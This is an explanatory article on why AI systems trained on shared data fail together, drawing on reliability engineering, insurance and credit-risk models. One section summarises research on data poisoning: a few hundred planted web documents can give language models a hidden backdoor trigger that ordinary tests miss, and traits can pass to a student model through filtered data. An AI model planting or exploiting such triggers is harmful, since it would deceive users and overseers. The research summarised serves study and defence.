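# Common-Cause and Idiosyncratic Failure in AI Systems: Why Shared Training Data Limits Diversification

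## Independent failures and failures with a shared cause

People who rely on AI systems often use several at once, expecting one to work when another fails. This protects well against idiosyncratic failures, which have a cause that affects only one system and so are independent of failures in the others. It protects poorly against common-cause failures, in which two or more systems fail through one shared cause, such as an error in data that all of them learned from.

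Suppose a software company has two AI models review every change to its code, and each model misses one fault in ten. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same fault one time in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10). Suppose instead that both models learned from the same tutorials, which recommend an insecure way of storing passwords, and that this is the only kind of fault either model misses. Then both models miss the same faults, and one fault in ten gets through, as it would with only one model. Each model catches 90 percent of faults in either case, so the company can tell the two cases apart only by running both models on the same faults and comparing the misses.

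Most real pairs probably lie somewhere between. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, describes the middle ground with a simple model: with some probability a shared component makes both parties miss together, and otherwise each misses independently. Put the company's reviewers into that model and let half of each one's misses be shared. Five percent of all faults then pass both reviewers through the blind spot. Each reviewer also misses about 5.3 percent of the remaining faults on its own, and the chance that both do so adds only about 0.3 percentage points. In total 5.3 percent of faults get through, or one in nineteen, and nearly all of them come from the shared half. (The shared fraction of the misses is what reliability engineers call the beta factor.)

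In this model, two reviewers with no component in common fail independently. *Who Audits Whom* treats that as an assumption, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose one fault in five is hard, and each reviewer misses half of the hard faults, independently of the other, and none of the easy ones. Each reviewer then misses one fault in ten. Both miss the same fault one time in twenty, which is five times the rate that independence would give. The shared cause is the difficulty of some faults, even though the reviewers have no component in common.

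### Redundancy, diversification and correlation

The company's second reviewer is an example of redundancy, the use of several components for one function so that the function survives if some of them fail. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical and electronic equipment, defines *redundancy* (2015) as "provision of more than one means for performing a function". Its entry *common cause failures* (2015) covers failures of several items that one would otherwise take to be independent, and notes that such failures make redundancy less effective.

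The benefit of adding reviewers depends on the fraction of failures they share. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, estimates that common causes typically account for one tenth of all failures in engineered systems. If that held for the code reviewers, one reviewer would let through 10 percent of faults, two would let through 1.8 percent, three 1.07 percent and four 1.01 percent. No number of reviewers would bring the figure below 1 percent, the probability of a shared miss. Jones therefore advises that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little. AI models may be less independent of each other than the machines behind the one-tenth figure, and if half of the misses were shared, even a second reviewer would do little good.

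Engineers usually guard against shared failures by making the spare different from the original. Electropedia's entry *diverse redundancy* (2015) describes redundant functions built from different designs or resources to make common-cause failures less likely. For the software company, that would mean buying the second reviewer from another developer. But it is harder to tell whether two reviewers differ in the respects that matter than whether, say, an electric and a hydraulic brake do.

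Diversification means lowering risk by spreading reliance over several systems whose failures do not coincide. It differs from redundancy in that each system carries part of the work and none stands in for another. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 customer requests a day and sends them all to one chatbot that breaks down on 1 percent of days, losing all of that day's requests. If the shop instead splits the requests evenly between two such chatbots that fail independently, it loses all of them on only one day in ten thousand and half of them on about two days in a hundred. The average loss is ten requests a day either way, but diversification makes losing all 1,000 in one day much rarer. The shop loses that protection if both chatbots run on the same underlying model and fail whenever it does.

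A correlation expresses how closely two things move together as a number between −1 and 1, with 0 for independent events. For the two code reviewers, one takes the rate at which both miss, subtracts the rate that independence would give, and divides by the largest value that this difference could have:

(joint miss rate − 0.01) / 0.09

Independent reviewers score 0, reviewers who share all their misses score 1, and the pair that shares half its misses scores about 0.47.

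Correlations of that size have been measured. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The models also tended to err toward the same label. "Contradiction" was the correct label for 16.5 percent of all items, but it made up 51 percent of the wrong answers on the items that every model got wrong. If the errors of the company's reviewers had a correlation of 0.39, about 4.5 percent of faults would pass both.

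*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found that three AI reviewers of the same paper tend to raise largely the same criticisms, so an editor often learns little from the second and third. This is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than the results from the nine judges, because three competent reviewers should agree about a paper's real flaws.

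### One event or a chain of events

Two systems can also fail together in a cascade, where the failure of one causes the failure of the other. For example, one code reviewer might approve a faulty change, and a second might see that approval and accept the change without checking it. Similarly, an outage at one AI provider might send its customers to a competitor, whose servers then fail under the load. In a common-cause failure, the same cause affects each system directly, as when several models learn the same error from one tutorial.

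One way to distinguish a shared cause from a cascade is to ask whether the second system would still have failed without the first. A reviewer trained on the bad tutorial would still miss the password fault if it worked alone, but a reviewer that deferred to its colleague might have caught it. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer therefore prevents the cascade but doesn't fix the errors learned from the tutorial. Correlation alone can't be used to tell the two apart, because both raise the rate of joint misses.

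Sources differ on whether cascading failures count as common-cause failures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failure in its 2022 glossary as failures of two or more structures, systems or components due to a single event or cause, and lists an unintended cascading effect among the possible causes. The deferring reviewer's failure is also a common-cause failure under that definition. The narrower definition, which excludes cascades, suits AI better because shared training data and outputs passed between models call for different countermeasures.

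The same glossary uses "common mode failure" only for common-cause failures in which the components fail in the same way. If a garbled file makes one reviewer crash and the other approve everything, the two have failed from a common cause but in different modes. The glossary also counts a component as failed from the moment it can't perform its function, even if nobody needs it yet, and notes that a fault in a backup may not show until the main system fails. A blind spot in a reviewing model is this type of fault, because it is present from the end of training but doesn't show until the model reviews work containing the kind of error it misses.

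### Words that change meaning between fields

Finance, engineering and statistics use conflicting terms for shared risk. In finance, "systematic" risk comes from shared causes and remains no matter how many holdings an investor pools. An example is a recession that lowers most share prices. Its opposite is idiosyncratic risk, such as a fire at one company's factory.

In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective control systems, "systematic" refers to how a fault arose. Electropedia's entry for *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its wording from the standard IEC 61508, describes a failure deterministically tied to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like. Its counterpart is the random hardware failure, such as a worn-out relay. Lundteigen and Rausand classify software faults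 as systematic in *Failures and Failure Classification*. A safety engineer would therefore call a flaw found only in one AI model's weights systematic, while an investor would call it idiosyncratic. From here on, "systematic risk" has its financial meaning.

According to a note in the standard, which the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems* reproduces, engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy, but not rates of systematic failure. This warning also applies to AI. A model's miss rate of one in ten depends on the particular set of faults it was tested on. With a different mix of faults, the rate may be quite different, and so may the overlap between that model's misses and another model's.

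"Systemic" refers to a whole system, so systemic risk in banking is the danger that the whole financial system stops working, whether from a common shock or a cascade of defaults. "Common cause" means nearly the opposite in statistical quality control of what it means in reliability engineering. Quality engineers use it for the ordinary variation of a stable process, such as the millilitre or two by which a filling machine over- or underfills each bottle. They would call a single event that ruined a whole batch a "special cause".

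### Why two companies' models may resemble each other

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one. They first collect and filter a vast amount of material from the internet. In pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. For text, the model usually predicts the next piece of a passage. Pretraining takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it on chosen examples and rewarding answers that people rate highly or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, those that a program verifies as correct. Many developers also use distillation,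 in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

Each of these stages can give rival models something in common. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both report more than ten trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Both list Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, as a source. Each company also runs its own web crawler, buys data from outside suppliers and trains on AI-written text. OpenAI reports that some of its synthetic data came from third parties' models.

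The summaries also list differences. Anthropic trained on physical texts it had acquired, and OpenAI trained on audio and video, which Anthropic's model did not use. Neither company discloses what share of its text came from Common Crawl, so the summaries show that the two collections overlap but not by how much. They may also omit shared sources. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that none of the summaries it assessed mentioned the datasets at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

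Models trained on the same sources need not share the same faults, because developers filter, mix and post-train differently. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, argues that a reviewing model makes partly independent errors if it comes from a different company than the model that wrote the code, but that the two will share blind spots on anything scarce in both training sets. It also argues that both models can miss the same fault when there is no written specification, whichever companies supply them. The reviewer can then compare code only with other code, so it cannot detect that the program does something its owner never wanted.

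### One case or many deployments

Asking whether systems will fail together can mean two things. A company with two code reviewers wants to know whether both will miss the same fault. An insurer that covers a thousand companies wants to know how large the total loss could be in a bad year. This matters to the insurer even if no company has a second reviewer.

The average loss is of little use to the insurer. Suppose each of the thousand companies runs a chatbot with a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, about ten chatbots fail in a typical year, and losses in the worst 5 percent of years average about $17 million. If all the chatbots run on one model and fail only together, they cause a $1 billion loss in one year out of a hundred and no loss in the rest. The worst five years in a hundred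 then include four years without losses, and their average is $200 million. The average loss in the worst 5 percent of years is called the expected shortfall at the 5 percent level. It is nearly twelve times as high when the chatbots fail together, although the expected loss is the same.

Insurers have begun to worry about AI failures with a shared cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once. He called this "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that the insurer WR Berkley proposed to exclude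 any claim that results from the use of AI in any form.

A measure that helps one company may not solve the insurer's problem. If all thousand companies buy the same two code reviewers, and the two are fully independent of each other, each company lets through one fault in a hundred instead of one in ten. But if a software library that all the companies use contains a fault that both reviewers miss, that fault gets through at every company.

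## Why a shared fault does not average out

For the insurer with a thousand customers, how much a larger pool steadies the loss per company depends on how correlated the companies' losses are.

### How many independent systems a pool is worth

Take K systems whose yearly losses all have the same variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean), and let any two of them have the correlation r. The average of the K losses then has the variance

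[K s² + K(K − 1) r s²] / K² = s² [r + (1 − r)/K]

On the left, K s² is the sum of the systems' variances, and the other term adds the covariance r s² for every pair, once in each order. On the right, the part that contains K shrinks toward zero as the pool grows, while r stays the same. Averaging a hundred independent systems cuts the variance to a hundredth of a single system's. If r = 0.2, averaging a hundred systems cuts it only to about a fifth, and averaging a million would barely reduce it further.

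It is often easier to ask how many independent systems would give an equally steady average. The average of n independent losses has the variance s²/n, so the answer is

n = K / [1 + (K − 1) r]

If the correlation between any two systems' errors is r = 0.2, averaging ten systems is equivalent to averaging 3.6 independent ones, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to averaging 4.8. Adding more systems can never raise this effective number above 1/r, which is 5 in this case.

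*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* takes its title from this formula. With an average correlation of 0.39, its nine language models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96, and an unlimited number of similar models to about 2.6. The correlations of individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a calculation that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16, so using a single r made little difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, derive a version of the formula that also allows the variances to differ, in which the floor is the average covariance between members of the pool.

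The effective number also depends on the measure. On three tasks that test reasoning about short texts, Li and colleagues found that 32 language models were worth about two independent votes when each answer was scored as right or wrong. When they instead measured how closely the models' mix of answers matched that of human annotators, the same models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 annotators, depending on the task.

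Variance does not measure an error that never changes. If every code reviewer always misses the same password fault, and the fault costs each company the same amount every year, it raises the average loss but not the variance. Pooling does not reduce such an error, even if r is zero.

### The common-shock theorem

Variance also says little about how bad the worst years are. To work that out, one has to specify where the correlation comes from. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper from two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, do so for a fleet of AI agents (AI systems that take actions as well as answering questions). They split the loss of each system k into a shared part and an own part:

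loss of system k = a_k × M × B + own loss of system k

B equals 1 if a common shock occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. A faulty update to a model that every agent runs on would be such a shock. M is the size of the shock, and the loading a_k measures how hard it hits system k. The loadings average 1. The systems' own losses are independent of the shock and of each other, and all follow the same distribution, with mean m and finite variance.

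This split also explains the floor in the variance formula. Averaging over more systems shrinks the variance from their individual parts toward zero but leaves the variance from the shared part. If every loading is 1, the shock gives any two systems a covariance of M²p(1 − p), which is the r s² that remains as the number of systems grows without limit.

The theorem is about the expected shortfall of the fleet's average loss in the worst 1 − t of cases, so t = 0.95 refers to the worst 5 percent. As the number of systems grows, the expected shortfall tends to

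Mp/(1 − t) + m

Suppose the shock causes a loss of 100 units per system and occurs in one year out of a hundred, and each system's own losses average 1 unit a year. The expected annual loss is then 2 units per system. At t = 0.95, the formula gives 100 × 0.01/0.05 + 1 = 21 units.

The fleet average equals M × B times the average loading, plus the average own loss. As the number of systems grows, the average own loss converges to m by the law of large numbers, and the average loading converges to 1 by assumption. The fleet average therefore converges to M × B + m, which is 1 in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and 101 in the remaining one. Adding more systems doesn't change these two values or their probabilities.

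If two random losses differ by d on average, their expected shortfalls differ by at most d/(1 − t), which is 20d in the example. The gap between the fleet average and its limit shrinks to zero, so the gap between their expected shortfalls does too.

The expected shortfall of M × B + m is M times the expected shortfall of B, plus m. This is because multiplying every loss by M multiplies the expected shortfall by M, and adding a fixed amount to every year's loss raises it by that amount. As in the insurer's case, the worst five years in a hundred are one shock year and four ordinary ones, so B averages p/(1 − t) = 0.2 over them. The expected shortfall of the whole loss is therefore 100 × 0.2 + 1 = 21.

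This last step holds only if p is at most 1 − t. If the shock came in one year out of ten, the worst 5 percent of years would all be shock years, and the floor would be M + m, or 101.

To see the effect of sharing the shock, suppose instead that each system has its own independent shock of the same size and probability. The table shows the expected shortfall per system in the worst 5 percent of years, with all other losses held at 1 unit.

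| Number of systems | Each system has its own shock | One shock hits every system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 21 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 21 |

As the fleet grows, the figure falls toward the expected loss of 2 if shocks are independent, but under a common shock even the largest fleet is no safer per system than a single system.

Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulation, using a 3 percent chance of a shock of size 1 and a mean own loss of 0.15. With these inputs, the expected loss is 0.18 and the theorem gives a floor of 0.75 for expected shortfall. Expected shortfall settled at 0.752 in simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents. This confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real fleets, because the inputs are illustrative.

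### The credit models behind the theorem

The theorem adapts a result about bank loans. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, assumes that a borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls below what it owes. The change in that value depends on a standardised score for each borrower:

score = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Z

Y is a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and Z is specific to each borrower. Both are normally distributed, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. Once Y is known, defaults are independent, so in a large portfolio the share of loans that default approaches the default probability for that value of Y, and only Y remains uncertain. Nagaraj and Lee's model has the same structure but replaces the economy with a shock that either happens or doesn't.

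In one of Vasicek's examples, each loan has a 1 percent chance of default and ρ is 0.4. A lender that wants to fail in only one year out of a thousand needs capital equal to 11.0 standard deviations of the portfolio loss. If the losses followed a normal distribution, 3.1 would be enough. In a one-in-a-thousand year, about 32 percent of the loans default.

The effective number in this example is also a poor guide to extreme losses. The correlation between defaults, as opposed to asset values, is only about 0.08, so by the variance formula the whole portfolio is as diversified as about thirteen independent loans. But thirteen truly independent loans would produce four or more defaults, a loss of similar proportions, only about once in 150,000 years. Two pools can have the same variance and very different worst years, so a low measured correlation between AI systems doesn't rule out a rare failure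 of a large part of the fleet.

Vasicek also requires that no small group of loans dominate the portfolio. The same condition applies to AI systems. If one system handles half of a company's work, its own failures don't average out, no matter how many small systems handle the other half.

Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, proved the result for much more varied portfolios, whose loans may differ in size, default probability and sensitivity to the economy. For any number of shared factors, the loss per dollar lent converges to its expected value given those factors. He also proved convergence for expected shortfall, but under further conditions, including that there is only one shared factor.

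In his calculations, each loan's own risk disappears quickly as the portfolio grows. To survive 99.5 percent of years, a lender with 200 loans of the middling credit grade BB needs capital worth 5.22 percent of the portfolio. With 5,000 such loans it needs 4.78 percent, and with infinitely many, 4.76 percent, so most of the risk in the 200-loan portfolio was already shared.

### Systems that respond to one another

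So far each system's loss has depended only on the shock and on its own luck. AI agents may also react to each other, as when trading agents sell because others are selling. Nagaraj and Lee model this by adding λ times the average loss of the other systems to each system's loss, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over the fleet, the equation becomes

fleet average = shared part + average own loss + λ × fleet average

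Solving for the fleet average gives the earlier result multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.5, the floor in the running example doubles from 21 to 42, and the expected loss from 2 to 4.

A constant λ amplifies a common shock but can't create one. Without the shock, the systems' own losses average out to 1 unit per system, which the multiplier raises to 2. The fleet loses that amount steadily every year, but there is no risk of an exceptionally bad year.

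The outcome is different if agents defer to each other more under stress. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, λ is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3 percent of the time. The agents share no model, prompt or tool, and their own losses average 0.15, but a large fleet has an expected loss of 0.173 and an expected shortfall of 0.292. Buying each agent from a different developer wouldn't lower the shortfall, because the stressful conditions are the shared cause.

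Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models replaced financial professionals in a trading game. The models followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals, which suggests a fairly low λ in ordinary conditions. Nobody has yet tested whether λ rises under stress.

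### What the result depends on

The theorem assumes a common shock but doesn't prove that systems trained on the same data will have one. If two models learned from the same web pages but made unrelated mistakes, p would be zero and their failures would average out.

In one simple case, shared data provably limits how much averaging can reduce variance. *Random Forests*, a textbook chapter, analyses a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of one training set. For a fixed training set, the trees vary independently around a common average prediction. But that average depends on which examples are in the training set, and adding trees can't remove the variance this causes. With infinitely many trees, it is the only variance left.

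The height of this floor varies with the method. *Random Forests* reports that the correlation between trees is typically 0.05 or lower, so a forest can be equivalent to twenty or more independent trees. Resampled means have a correlation of about 0.5, so averaging any number of them is equivalent to averaging at most two independent means. Developers of large language models use overlapping collections of text, not resamples of a single collection. The forest result therefore supports the idea that shared data can create a floor, but does not provide an estimate of its height for language models.

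The measured correlations between language models don't supply that estimate either. They describe how errors coincide across test questions when the training data are fixed, whereas the correlation in the forest formula describes how predictions would vary together across new draws of the training data. *Random Forests* warns against confusing the two.

Even where a common shock is plausible, its probability is hard to estimate because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, an operator may have seen one fleet-wide event or none. In the running example, a shock probability of 0.1 percent gives a floor of 3, while 5 percent gives 101. Ten years without a shock would be unsurprising at either probability, since even at 5 percent they would occur 60 percent of the time. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing ways of building a fleet than for predicting its losses.

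In a large fleet, only the average loading matters. If half the systems avoid the shock and the rest still take its full force, the average loading falls to 0.5 and the floor falls from 21 to 11. In practice, systems taken off one shared model will probably be moved to another, which can have a shock of its own.

Suppose the fleet is split evenly between two models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a shock in any year. All the systems now fail together once in ten thousand years instead of once in a hundred, but a shock hits half the fleet in about two years out of a hundred. The expected shortfall in the worst 5 percent of years is still 21, because those years include all the shock years and the total damage from shocks is unchanged. In the worst 1 percent of years, it falls from 101 to about 51.5. With ten models, the 5 percent figure also falls, to 11.9, as it does for ten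 separate systems in the table. A company that looks only at the 5 percent figure could wrongly conclude that adding a second model does not reduce its risk.

Errors in real models may have several partly shared causes at once, some common to one developer's models and others to nearly all models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, had 21 configurations of language models judge the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so choosing different families helped, but most of the correlation remained. If these figures held for larger panels, any number of judges from one family would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent judges, and a panel with one judge from each of many families to at most 2.9.

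Gordy considered the assumption of a single shared factor "empirically untenable" even for banks. He gives the example of a bank that lends only in the United States merging with another. If the second bank also lends only there, the merger brings no diversification, because the risks specific to individual borrowers have already averaged out within each bank. If the second bank lends in Europe, the merger partly diversifies the risk from the American economy, as long as the two economies don't move in perfect step, so the merged bank needs less capital than the two did separately.

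Risk shared by AI systems likewise cannot be diversified away within a particular pool, but it can be reduced by adding a system from outside it. A hundred systems with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and another system of the same kind would add about 0.002. A system with the same variance but independent of all the others would add 1 if the company gave it about 17 percent of the work. With an equal share of about 1 percent, it would add only about 0.1. For the company with the code reviewers, a human reviewer or a checking program with fixed rules may come closer to independence than another language model would, although faults that are hard for any reviewer to catch would still create some correlation.

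## How training data put the same fault into many models

An error in training data causes a common failure only if it enters the data of several models and each of them learns it. A tutorial that teaches an insecure way to store passwords enters the data of several models if their developers' crawlers collect it. Whether the models learn the error depends on what else their training data contains about passwords and on how post-training changes their behavior. Errors can also come from documents planted by attackers, text generated by other models, and the examples and ratings developers use in post-training.

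### Errors and gaps in web text

Teams that build training collections often gather the same pages without coordinating. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) pooled public collections of web text in three languages and removed near-duplicates, meaning documents that share most of their five-character strings. This shrank the Arabic text by 41 percent, the Turkish by 45 and the Hindi by 42. Some of the overlap comes from teams building on each other's work. CulturaX, for example, includes text from mC4, an earlier multilingual collection.

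Developers also have a reason to prefer text that their competitors use. When Alrashed and Orabona trained a model only on Arabic documents found in at least two collections, it scored 0.161 on their benchmarks, compared with 0.154 for a model trained on the best single collection. They reason that a page that passes several teams' filters is more likely to be good. But a well-written tutorial with one bad recommendation would probably pass those filters too.

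Similar filters can also leave similar gaps in training data. The filter behind C4, a widely used collection, rejects lines without English end punctuation, but Arabic writers often omit end punctuation online. ArabicWeb24, which was built with filters designed for Arabic, contains much text that other teams had dropped. Removing near-duplicates left 94 percent of its documents, compared with 56 percent for FineWeb-2, a general multilingual collection. Models trained only on the general collections would all lack that text and might fail on the same questions, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer.

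Training doesn't reproduce every error in the data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model assigned to it and to all the wrong solutions his error generator could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would score 50 percent.

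When the wrong solutions contained unrelated errors, models with 86 million weights scored 59 percent, so training had partly filtered the errors out. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, the 86-million-weight models scored 48.8 percent, and no size of model favoured the correct solutions. Training can sometimes partly filter out a consistent error too. With a different single false rule, 55.6 percent of the probability went to the correct solution. But in models with up to 3 billion weights, making the choice of wrong answer predictable from the problem moved the score from 5 points above an even split to 7 points below it.

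These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may filter errors better. But the experiment suggests that scattered mistakes partly cancel out during a model's training, while the same mistake repeated across many pages is more likely to survive. It is also more likely to appear in several developers' data. A developer can remove the pages or reward the right answer in post-training, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

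*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four commercial language models on features of 300 writing systems, such as reading direction, and found that the models' errors leaned the same way on the same features. The paper attributes this to the written record that all the models learned from, but it doesn't trace the errors to particular documents.

### Planted documents

An attacker can also put a fault into web text on purpose, a practice called data poisoning. Earlier work assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger collections harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.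 Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. When the team poisoned a later stage of training, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their percentage, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

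This makes poisoning a plausible common cause, because collecting more text gives a developer little protection. If two developers' crawlers pick up the same few hundred poisoned documents, both models could acquire the same fault, however much other text each was trained on. But the experiments put the documents directly into the training data, so they don't show that planted text would get past the filters of two real developers.

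Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar planted behaviour. They did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training, and earlier studies are inconclusive. Developers can also search their data for planted documents or try to provoke the hidden behaviour in the finished model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find it, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. If the company's two code reviewers shared a hidden trigger, their misses on ordinary faults could still look independent.

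### Text written by other models

A model's output can reach other models through the web. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) tracked invented people whose names language models use repeatedly, and found them in online fiction, essays and videos. One pen name has 88 books on Amazon, with Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as recurring protagonists. A crawler that collects such pages adds one model's habits to the training data of later models, including those built by other companies.

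In distillation, developers deliberately train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can learn the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, and a teacher that has learned something incorrectly will tend to repeat the same error. In Krestnikov's experiments, training mostly failed to filter out these repeated errors. Developers can discard wrong answers in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. They have no such check for advice or historical explanation, so two students of the same teacher may both inherit its errors in those areas.

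A trait can pass from a teacher model to a student model through training data that don't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025. Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

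Removing every mention of a trait from the data doesn't always stop it from spreading. But Cloud and colleagues found no transmission when the teacher and student came from different base models (the products of pretraining). A trait is therefore unlikely to spread this way between models that two companies pretrained separately.

Nief and colleagues found further limits in open models. The student picked up the teacher's trait when they trained a small add-on to its weights, a common method called LoRA that takes little compute, but not when they trained all the weights. Add-ons that were too small or too large weakened the effect. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 percent when there were no instructions, compared with a baseline of 9 percent. The effect didn't appear in Llama 3.1, an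 open model from Meta. Errors visible in the teacher's answers are probably the greater concern for most buyers, since a student can learn them whatever its base model.

### Examples and ratings in post-training

Developers who pretrain on different text may still use similar examples and ratings afterwards. Recurring names in AI-written fiction are a harmless example of how much influence a small amount of such data might have. The invented name Elias Thorne combines two of them. *The Ghost Couple* reports that Google's Gemini used the name Aris Thorne at a peak rate of 93 percent. The work on "Elias" began with *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026).

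Researchers asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story, and collected 20,000 stories. "Elias" appeared in 26.5 percent of them and "lighthouse" in 51.2 percent. At least one of eleven such words appeared in 88.3 percent. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source only in the training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, which is public. "Elias" was rare in the pretraining text, at about four occurrences per million words even in fiction. In the stories used for post-training, it occurred 53 times per million words, still far below the 2,428 in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the eleven words. Their share rose from 3 percent of stories in the first stage, where the model imitates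 example answers, to 8 percent in the next, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and 11 percent in the last, where it earns rewards for its own answers.

Hamilton and Mimno infer that the other developers probably used some of the same data, but could not inspect those developers' data. They also suggest that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories. If so, the developers' similar aims, along with any shared examples, contributed to the shared habit.

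The post-training data may contain the habits of other models. About 59,000 of the 78,958 stories came from sources derived from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The names of some other sources include "r1" and "qwq", which are also the names of reasoning models from two Chinese developers. A developer that uses a public dataset may therefore be indirectly distilling a competitor's model.

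Each model family also has its own set of recurring people, according to *The Ghost Couple*. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that Gemini Flash Lite favours "Elias" in several languages, while "Tiber", which Google's Gemma models favour, appears in only one. A single shared dataset would not easily explain these differences.

A few examples can have a large effect if they reinforce what a model already tends to do. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors on a base model from the Llama 3.1 family. They first trained it on 950 general examples of instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors that showed the format but used none of the images under study. The model already produced some images more often than others, such as time as a river. They then added one metaphor for each of five topics. The added image appeared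 in 48 to 92 percent of later answers if it was already the model's most common image for that topic, but in only 1 to 12 percent if it was the sixth most common. The model did not adopt the image of time as a sandwich from a single example, but did after five to seven repetitions.

Shared post-training data could therefore bring out the same existing tendency in several models. A developer might not remove it by switching to different examples, because it was there before post-training began. Its origin is unclear, because Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that how often an image appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which image a model preferred.

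### Separating data from architecture and method

Models that share training data usually resemble each other in other ways too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated forecasting errors in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It lists overlapping data, similar training on human ratings and similar architecture (the arrangement of a network's computing units) as possible explanations, but doesn't separate their effects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture share more errors, but this association doesn't identify the cause.

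*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to test the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that when systems share components such as training data or a base model, more people will be failed by all of them. The researchers measured how often every system failed the same person and divided this by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. The two code reviewers that share half their misses would score 5.3 on this measure.

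To test the effect of sharing training data, researchers trained simple models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone was employed and whether that person had health insurance. The models learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same dataset. Models that shared a sample generally failed together more often, although their individual error rates were almost identical to those of models trained on separate samples. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew.

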